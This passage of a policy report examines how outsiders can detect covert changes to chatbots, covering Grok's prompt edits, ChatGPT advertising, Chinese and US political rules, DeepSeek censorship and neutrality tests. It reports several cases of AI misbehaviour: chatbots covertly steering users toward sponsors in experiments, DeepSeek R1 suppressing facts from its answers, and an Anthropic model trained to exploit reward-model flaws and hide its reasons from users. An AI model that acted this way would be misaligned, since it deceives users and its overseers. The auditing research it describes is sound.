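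An auditor can narrow down the cause by adding control questions on nonpolitical subjects, such as arithmetic or recipes. If those answers change on the same day as the political ones, the company has probably updated or replaced the whole model. If only the answers about immigration change, a targeted instruction is more likely. The permutation test works for both sets of questions. If a model's weights are public, the auditor can also run a private copy and test whether the commercial service still gives similar answers.

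Billing data can suggest that a company has added hidden text to a request, but not what the text says. Companies charge developers by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word, and report how many tokens each request used. Convovo had added no system prompt of its own, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 more tokens than the researchers had sent. The researchers could neither read nor remove the extra text. It may be the kind of inserted prompt that xAI used to publish, but outsiders can't confirm that.

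Even so, the number is worth recording every day. If it rose from 1,240 to 1,300 overnight, an auditor could infer that someone had probably edited the hidden text and check whether the answers had shifted at the same time. The auditor would miss an edit that kept the length the same, or any change made through training.

Auditors can also track what a model prefers, instead of how it phrases its answers. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models, including Grok 4.3, choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, and turns thousands of these choices into a ranking. A ranking is easier to interpret than a difference between vectors. If a politician suddenly rose from 40th to 5th place, auditors would see that something had changed and whom it favoured. But forced choices are unlike most real conversations, and Convovo's results show that a model that picks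 a side through the API may refuse to do so in the app.

### Continuous public monitoring

All these comparisons need answers collected before the change, unless the old prompt is public. Metaxa and Engler (2026) make this their main argument in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a proposal the Carnegie Endowment published in August. They want researchers to ask many chatbots the same questions every day or week and keep the results, as economists do with household and labour market surveys.

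Some of this work already exists. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, sends weekly queries on hundreds of topics. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, its results indicated that GPT-4.1 might have begun refusing many more questions about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused questions about abortion more often, then returned to its normal rate within a week.

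Metaxa and Engler present these as possible signs of internal company decisions, but say they can't prove a causal link. Some caution is also justified because a system that tests 300 topics each week at the 5% significance level will flag about 15 by chance, and it is often easy to find a news event that seems to explain one of them. A false alarm would also look like a spike that disappears after a week.

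Their preliminary research suggests repeating each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. That is enough to detect large changes but not moderate ones. If a chatbot refuses a question 2 times out of 20 one week and 6 times out of 20 the next, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Monitors would have to combine several questions on a topic, or several weeks of answers, to detect such a shift.

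Asking five chatbots one question on each of 300 topics, 20 times a week, produces 30,000 answers a week, or about 1.56 million a year, in one language and from one location. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to make research access cheaper, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also want a future US administration to fund the work through the National Science Foundation, and legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits, because some social media companies have sued researchers.

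Even a well-funded monitor using fresh accounts might get different answers from those a long-standing user sees, because chatbots increasingly remember facts about their users and adapt to them. Monitors would also have to rotate some of their questions and keep them secret for a time, because a company that knew the questions could leave its answers to them unchanged while altering others. Rotating the questions would make the record less consistent.

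Weekly monitoring would probably have missed the most notorious Grok incident, in May. If the behaviour lasted six hours, one check at a random time each week would have had about a 4% chance of catching it, and one check at a random time each day would have had a 25% chance. Users noticed it anyway because Grok was answering questions about baseball with replies about South Africa. Monitoring would be more useful for a case like Grok's softer answers about Musk and Trump in April 2025, which lasted for weeks. With a record of dated answers, researchers could have checked whether that change began with a model update.

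## Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to users in the United States, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a last resort. The company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. No public evidence shows that it has broken this promise, but outsiders can't easily check. A chatbot that secretly favoured advertisers could benefit any of more than 100,000 businesses, whereas the suspected beneficiary of Grok's changes was usually Musk.

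### How OpenAI places ads

Ads appear below ChatGPT's replies, visually separated from the text and labeled "sponsored". According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost plan, but not on Plus, Pro or the plans for businesses and schools. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and can also use past chats and past reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

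EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects ads. Software converts the conversation into search queries and vectors to find matching ads, and a language model nominates candidates. Filters check that each candidate is relevant and allowed, and an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the ad. All of this runs on separate code from the system that writes the answers. This separation makes it less likely that ads will accidentally influence answers, but outsiders can't infer from it what OpenAI rewards when it trains the answering model.

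The programme has grown quickly. On 31 August OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue would total $1 billion over a year at its current pace. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

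Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran a sock-puppet audit with 91 accounts and collected 3,602 ads. They found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads, though the researchers can't say why. Each extra $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of seeing an ad by 2%, so a $50,000 difference would cut the odds by more than half.

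SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT and saw ads on about 26% of them. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports rates of 28.69% for healthcare prompts and 28.76% for news and politics. OpenAI had said at launch that, during its test, ads would not appear near topics like health or politics. The rates don't necessarily show that OpenAI broke this promise, because the categories are broad enough to include prompts that aren't sensitive, such as one about a newspaper subscription. OpenAI had also said that it would expand as its safeguards matured.

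### What other companies do

Google shows ads in AI Mode, where SE Ranking found them on 29.45% of commercial queries. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). Microsoft introduced chatbot ads before Google or OpenAI. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) noted in *GenAI Advertising* that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already carried ads and that its successor, Copilot, used people's chat history to personalise them.

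Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, but in August 2025 xAI's owner, Elon Musk, told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. This could put paid content inside the answers themselves.

If a company pledges not to show ads, any user who sees one knows the company has broken its pledge. A hidden preference would be just as hard to find in Claude as in ChatGPT, although a company without advertisers has less reason to create one.

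### A preference inside the answer

A labelled ad leaves the answer above it unchanged. Users can scroll past it, and auditors can count how often it appears. But a commercial preference inside the answer looks like ordinary advice.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which vacuum cleaner is best for pet hair. The chatbot praises a sponsor's model at length and adds that a rival's is noisy. Both statements may be true, but a neutral answer would also have mentioned that the sponsored model's battery runs down in 20 minutes, and the user never sees that answer.

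OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, a format that falls between these two cases, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent will presumably favour that business, but the user has at least chosen to talk to it. In an interview in AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's representative expected ad formats to become "more native", meaning closer to the content around them.

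OpenAI's advertising plans have drawn some suspicion from the start. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an unsigned online guide, cites a December 2025 report in The Information about internal mock-ups that suggested sponsored content could get priority in answers. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected the product's direction.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, reports the largest experiment. In early 2026, the researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

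The detection score below shows what share of the books a participant identified as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
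| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion by the chatbot had a large effect on whether people chose sponsored books, while listing those books first had little. The chatbot that hid its purpose was less persuasive than the one that did not, because it avoided some persuasive techniques. Even so, about 14 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book with it than with neutral descriptions, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

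Labels may help more than the researchers' summary suggests. The warning and labels together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range for the true effect runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would still leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

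The chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often attached warnings to the alternatives. Conversations with more of these warnings were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the warnings, so they can't show that the warnings caused it. An auditor who counted only praise for the sponsor would miss the warnings.

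The stakes were low. Participants expected to receive the book free, and many may have cared little which of several suitable novels they got. People would probably resist more if a chatbot steered them to a laptop that cost $300 more.

Tang and colleagues had also found that many people miss ads in chatbot answers, in a smaller experiment with 179 participants. Their chatbot inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answer. Participants saw either no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed them. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason not to label its ads.

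Other researchers have tested models without human participants. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured a sponsor. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work and found that users could defend themselves by asking for a comparison table, which cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations to zero for two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models.

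That helps shoppers but can mislead auditors. An auditor who asked for comparison tables might conclude that a chatbot was neutral even if it steered everyone who asked an ordinary question.

### How to test OpenAI's promise

SE Ranking's study offers a first hint about whether ChatGPT favors advertisers. ChatGPT named the advertiser in 4.44% of the answers above its ads, and Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a mention much more likely. The figure can't support that conclusion without knowing how often ChatGPT would have named those brands anyway. If it would have done so in 2% of answers, 4.44% would be more than double the normal rate. Even a higher rate wouldn't show that buying ads leads to mentions, because the ad system reads the conversation and might show a brand's ad because the answer named the brand.

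A better test would compare answers to the same questions from free accounts with ads on and with ads off, and from before and after a brand started advertising. The first comparison could show whether ChatGPT favoured advertisers only in conversations with ads. The second is needed because, if ChatGPT favoured advertisers in everyone's answers, both sets of accounts would show the same bias.

The auditor could recruit 60 pairs of similar brands that had never advertised in ChatGPT and toss a coin to decide which brand in each pair buys ads. Without the coin toss, brands might start advertising just as they launched a new product, and the launch itself could earn them more mentions. The ads need not cost much. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* describes the company's own campaign, which got more than 97,000 views in about two weeks. *How to Make Brand Content More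 Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) gives the launch price as $60 per thousand views. At that price, 60 brands could each buy a tenth as many views as SE Ranking got for about $35,000 in total.

For several weeks before and after the purchase, testers would ask ordinary shopping questions from each account at the same times of day, with memory switched off and a new chat for each question. They would have to keep accounts with ads on within the lower message limit for accounts with ads off. ChatGPT Plus accounts would make a poor ad-free group because paying users may get a different model.

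A program would then remove the ads, dates and account details, so that the people scoring the answers couldn't tell which group each came from. The scorers would record whether an answer named each brand, how early it did so, how many words it spent on the brand and what warnings it gave. They would score the sponsor's competitors in the same way, since a chatbot can also help a sponsor by disparaging them.

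The results for accounts with ads on might look like this:

| Brands | Named before | Named after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought ads | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Did not buy ads | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

The comparison brands suggest that one point of the rise would have happened anyway, which leaves two points for advertising. Detecting a two-point effect at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 8,900 independent answers in each of the four groups, or roughly 35,000 in total, which is fewer than in SE Ranking's sample. But repeated answers about one brand are not independent, so adding brands would help more than asking about the same ones again.

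Comparison brands matter because ChatGPT's treatment of brands also changes for reasons other than advertising. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* calls a shift in brand visibility from 1 December 2025 a "smoking gun". Halliday reports that citations on brand queries fell 41% after the ads launched and recovered by March. Ordinary updates to the model or its web search could explain both changes.

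Even a positive result would need follow-up, because ads might prompt people to write about a brand online, and ChatGPT could then find those pages when it searches the web. The auditor could repeat the questions without web search to see whether the difference remained.

#### What the test would miss

Slow changes made in training would be the hardest to catch. Suppose OpenAI rewarded its model for answers that tended to lead to purchases. The model might gradually start recommending a new washing machine instead of explaining how to repair the old one. No brand would gain on its comparison brand, and accounts with ads on and off would get the same advice, so the test would find nothing. An auditor could ask repair questions for years, but each new model differs from the last for many reasons, so training records would be much better evidence.

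The test would use small brands, so it would also miss any favours that OpenAI gave only to its largest customers. Some ads could reach the answer without OpenAI's involvement. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside servers that supply data and tools to chatbots and place ads in the results the model reads. Such ads could influence answers whether an account has ads on or off.

### The law on undisclosed payment

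In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including misleading omissions that are likely to affect what people buy. Its 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an ad as deceptive if people can't recognise that it is an ad. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) accordingly interprets US rules as requiring a marker on ads inserted into a chatbot's answers. In 2013, the FTC told search engines that people should be able to distinguish paid results from natural ones, whatever form search took in future. A 2023 FTC staff blog post extended this to generative AI, saying that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering an answer.

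The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products. The agency alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders, and the operators paid $350,000. If OpenAI secretly sold influence over ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could similarly treat its promise as a false statement, and could also accuse it of failing to label paid content.

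The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. It bans search results that conceal paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking, and it defines ranking as the prominence given to a product, whatever technology is used to present it. A court would still have to decide whether a question to a chatbot counts as a search query. If the question does not count as one, the directive's general ban on hiding the commercial purpose of a practice could still apply, if the concealment was likely to affect a buyer's decision.

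The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads, say who paid for them, and explain how they chose the audience. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, so a private chat service may not qualify. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and persuading a user to buy an overpriced flight would rarely meet that threshold.

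Neither American nor European authorities appear to have brought a case over paid influence hidden in a chatbot's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that regulators explicitly prohibit such influence, require regular independent audits, and keep the staff who optimise ads apart from those who shape the model's behaviour. It also cites California's SB-942 as a possible template, but that law deals with identifying AI-generated images, video and audio, and would not require chatbots to disclose paid recommendations.

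## Political requirements set by governments: China and the United States

A government can write its preferences for AI systems into law or contracts. China requires feeds and chatbots that serve its public to follow a political line. Since July 2025 the United States has made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Both sets of rules are public, but users rarely learn how companies turn them into training data, filters and instructions, so the resulting adjustments can still be covert.

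### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and to prominently display material that reflects them, such as on the first screen of an app and in lists of trending searches. The same rules forbid companies to manipulate rankings to influence public opinion, so companies have to adjust their feeds to serve the state's political ends but may not do so for their own.

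A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the algorithm's type and use and includes the company's own risk assessment. Companies must also tell users that an algorithm is choosing what they see, publish its basic principles and purpose, and let users turn off personalised recommendations. The rules do not require companies to publish a list of the subjects they promote or hide.

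The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this approach to chatbots offered to the public in mainland China. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that, for example, incites subversion or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration.

A 2024 technical standard shows how developers prepare for that assessment. They compile at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test it on samples of both. It must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group must include questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that refused everything political would fail. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to answer many political questions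 acceptably, and users are less likely to notice an omission in an answer than a refusal.

### What studies of DeepSeek found

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with downloadable weights, and researchers have studied it more closely than most Chinese models. The refusal rate they measure depends heavily on the questions they ask. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the study behind AI Watchman, recorded refusals to 2.5% of English prompts and 2.7% of Chinese ones between July and September 2025. The prompts covered social issues in general, so these low rates are weak evidence of how the model handles the subjects that matter most to Chinese censors.

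The topics DeepSeek refused also varied with the language. It more often refused questions about freedom of speech and liberalism in China when asked in English, and questions about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when asked in Chinese. The overall refusal rates were similar, so an auditor who compared only those rates would have missed the difference.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. But DeepSeek's refusal rate was highest in Arabic, not Chinese, and Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot popular in China, showed no clear tendency to protect Chinese figures. Refusals can have causes other than state censorship, such as weak training in a language.

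Omissions are harder to count because the auditor has to know what a full answer would contain. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for omissions by comparing R1's visible reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer, particularly material about government accountability and collective action. Finding a fact in the reasoning but not in the answer is good evidence of suppression, but this method can't reveal facts that the model leaves out of both.

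#### Hosted service and downloadable weights

Some prompts in that study produced no answer, only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The researchers were using DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company can add filters around the model. Those filters don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on another computer.

The downloaded version of R1 retains much of the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that this version censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or about 13%, which suggests that R1 acquired many of its restrictions in its own later training. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models, though, because the set includes only prompts that R1 censors.

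An auditor with open weights can find where a restriction comes from by asking the hosted service and a private copy the same question. If only the hosted service refuses, the cause is probably a filter or a system prompt. If both refuse, the restriction is probably in the weights. The private copy also stays the same, and the company can't see the questions the auditor asks it or recognise the auditor from them.

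Open weights also allow tests that a chat window does not. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that writes the first words of a model's reply or reasoning. The model then continues from those words and lists subjects it would normally avoid. The program found 31 of 36 forbidden topics in a model whose developers had published their safety training data. It then found subjects sensitive to the Communist Party in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1.

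That model skipped its usual reasoning in 96% of its refusals in a test set, which suggests that it had memorised them. But when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on harmless questions, it refused only 3 of 100. Missing reasoning was therefore a useful sign of a refusal but mostly not the cause.

#### Political terms and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that political terms in requests also affected the quality of R1's code. Without such terms, 19% of the programs R1 wrote had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning.

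CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of the model's political training. That explanation needs better evidence, though the refusals are easier to attribute to politics. The requests behind the two headline figures differ in more than politics, since one adds an industrial plant and a remote region, and a model might write worse code for places that rarely appear in its training data. The same request with Nepal in place of Tibet would be a fairer comparison. Independent replication would also be useful, because CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software.

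### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

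The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this part of the order comes close to banning covert adjustment, because it prohibits a partisan slant only when it is hidden from the user. But the order names one ideology as its main example, so a vendor could reasonably expect officials to look harder for a slant to the left.

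In December, the budget office followed with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance that set two levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | Acceptable use policy; summary documents about the model, system or data; user guides; a way to report biased answers |
| Enhanced, if the agency asks | System prompts; types of filtered output; results and methods of bias tests; training done abroad; changes made to comply with the rules of other governments; changes made by resellers |

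Disclosure at the minimum level would probably not reveal a political instruction like the one a Grok employee added in February 2025, because system prompts are covered only at the enhanced level. The disclosures also go to agencies, not the public. An agency can ask about changes made for China, the EU or California, but the list has no equivalent item for changes made at the request of the federal government.

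### The rules in late 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent most of the year working on a standard clause. Its March draft required vendors to make commercial efforts to ensure neutrality. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the June draft removed the reference to commercial efforts and required vendors to ensure neutrality.

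The final version is much weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the unbiased AI principles. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026.

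It also requires vendors to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or reduces the truthfulness of answers. No other American rule discussed so far requires notice of changes to a chatbot's behaviour. However, the vendor initially decides whether a change has increased bias, and it may not have measured the effect. Grok's February instruction lasted at most six days, so a vendor could make and reverse a similar change before the report was due.

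A day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order and the guidance was mandatory and gave them contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

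### Supporters, critics and the Constitution

Supporters say taxpayers should not pay for models that distort facts for political reasons. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images. This matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini in February 2024, which Google attributed to tuning meant to show a range of people. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, warned that DEI could lead to "algorithmic discrimination", as MeriTalk reported. Some measurements also support the complaint that models are politically slanted. 林 cites a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and never gave purely right-leaning arguments.

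Industry's main objection is that vendors can't guarantee neutrality. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the June draft's version of the principles infeasible. It also objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" for testing. An agency could partly meet this second objection by publishing its method and keeping only the test questions secret.

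Civil liberties groups worry more about who defines ideology. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that "unsolicited ideological content" could be code for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes the concern less hypothetical. According to 林, Trump called the company "woke" and temporarily ordered agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

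The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* identifies a conflict of interest that would exist under any president. The agencies that test models for hidden objectives belong to the executive branch, which also controls chip export licences, antitrust cases and contracts. They have good reason to look for loyalty to China or a developer, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. A company might also anticipate what officials want without being asked. The essay proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the GAO, with results published where possible. Congress has partisan interests too, but the evaluator would at least not report to the officials who award contracts.

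#### The limit set by Moody v. NetChoice

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that selecting and ordering other people's posts can be expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

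A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would therefore face a serious challenge. However, the court did not decide how far this protection extends to text that a model writes, or whether it covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The ruling protects a company whether its feed is slanted or neutral, so it gives users no right to a balanced one.

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Like any buyer, an agency can specify what it wants a product to do. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A neutrality requirement for the version of a model that agencies use is therefore easier to defend than one that determines what the public gets. In practice the two are hard to separate, because training a separate model for the government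 is expensive. The order refers to how developers build their models as well as how agencies configure them.

### Measuring neutrality with paired prompts

An agency needs a way to measure neutrality before it can enforce it. One method is to make equivalent requests about opposing sides and compare the answers, since either answer might seem reasonable alone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, used 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms.

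A second model graded the answers on two measures. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, caveats and scepticism. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the answers deal directly with the request. The researchers use both because a model could be balanced by hedging everything, or helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names.

The table also includes Even-handedness, a test from Anthropic that measures whether a model helps or declines both sides alike.

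| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise GPT-5.5 as 90% even-handed, while a critic could truthfully say that it scored 38% for balanced rhetoric. The name Helpfulness Consistency is also misleading, because the grader scores each answer separately and the researchers average the scores. If the three grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both.

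Phan and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-14B to be more consistent, using about 1,000 prompts. For the rhetorical part, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and Qwen earned the highest reward for answers midway between them. This worked well on their measures, but a developer could create a slant with the same procedure by rewarding answers slightly to one side of the midpoint. The researchers acknowledge that if the reference answers are lopsided, the trained model will treat the lopsided midpoint as balanced.

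### How much the system prompt matters

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues tested how far instructions can move a model's political answers. They gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok. Each model completed it ten times without political instructions and ten times under each of 12 system prompts describing personas, from a moderate economic leftist to a hardline authoritarian, for a total of 63,700 answers.

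The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. The researchers say the prompts' share is high partly because they designed the prompts to span the political range, so the figures don't show that system prompts cause 90% of the political differences between chatbots in everyday use.

The share of variance that prompts explain depends on how far they move the models' scores. Suppose two models score 40 and 44 on a left–right scale, a between-model variance of 4. Three prompts that move both scores by −30, 0 and +30 points add a variance of 600, so the prompt explains 600 ÷ 604, or 99%, of the total. If the prompts move the scores by only −1, 0 and +1, they add a variance of 0.67 and explain 14%. Bućan and colleagues cite a study that kept the persona fixed and varied only the wording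 of the questionnaire, in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance.

The finding still matters for detection because it shows how much an operator could change a model's answers without retraining it. An agency that tests a model without the system prompt used in deployment learns little about the answers its staff will get.

### Why no test has a neutral zero point

Measuring political bias requires a zero point, and any way of choosing one involves a political judgment. Suppose one party wants a top tax rate of 30%, the other wants 50%, and the median voter wants 36%. A chatbot that recommends 40% is exactly midway between the parties but to the left of the median voter. If the first party then moves to 20%, the midpoint falls to 35%, and the chatbot appears to have moved left although its answer is the same. Economists might favour a different rate still. Phan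 and colleagues accept that the midpoint of an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

Refusing to take sides doesn't solve the problem. Without political instructions, one Qwen model in the study by Bućan and colleagues chose the neutral option 81.6% of the time, while one Gemini model chose it 6.4% of the time. Neutral answers may suit a dispute about tax rates, but they would be wrong on a factual question where only one party accepts the evidence. The order's two principles could also conflict there, because a truthful answer would favour one side.

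Paired prompts don't need a scale, but someone has to decide which subjects are equivalent. Islam and Christianity are both religions, but an American might see Islam as a minority faith that needs protection and Christianity as the majority faith. Treating the two equally is also a position, though many people would support it.

A model's apparent neutral point also shifts with language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that prompt wording and answer format can also shift a model's position, so one pass through a questionnaire is unreliable.

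An auditor looking for a covert adjustment doesn't need to define what counts as politically neutral, because the auditor only has to check whether the same chatbot now answers the same prompts differently. An agency deciding whether a model is neutral enough to buy does need a definition. It could at least publish that definition so that vendors and voters can dispute it.

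## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted objective

When auditors question a commercial chatbot and find nothing suspicious, they usually can't learn whether it has no hidden objective or they missed it. Researchers avoid this problem by training an objective into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then check the auditors' answers and vary their access to the model to see what helps.

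### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which used a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The altered model exploited these invented flaws, including some it had never practised on, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits. It also hid its reasons from users, so someone who asked why a sushi recipe contained chocolate might be told that it added depth of flavour.

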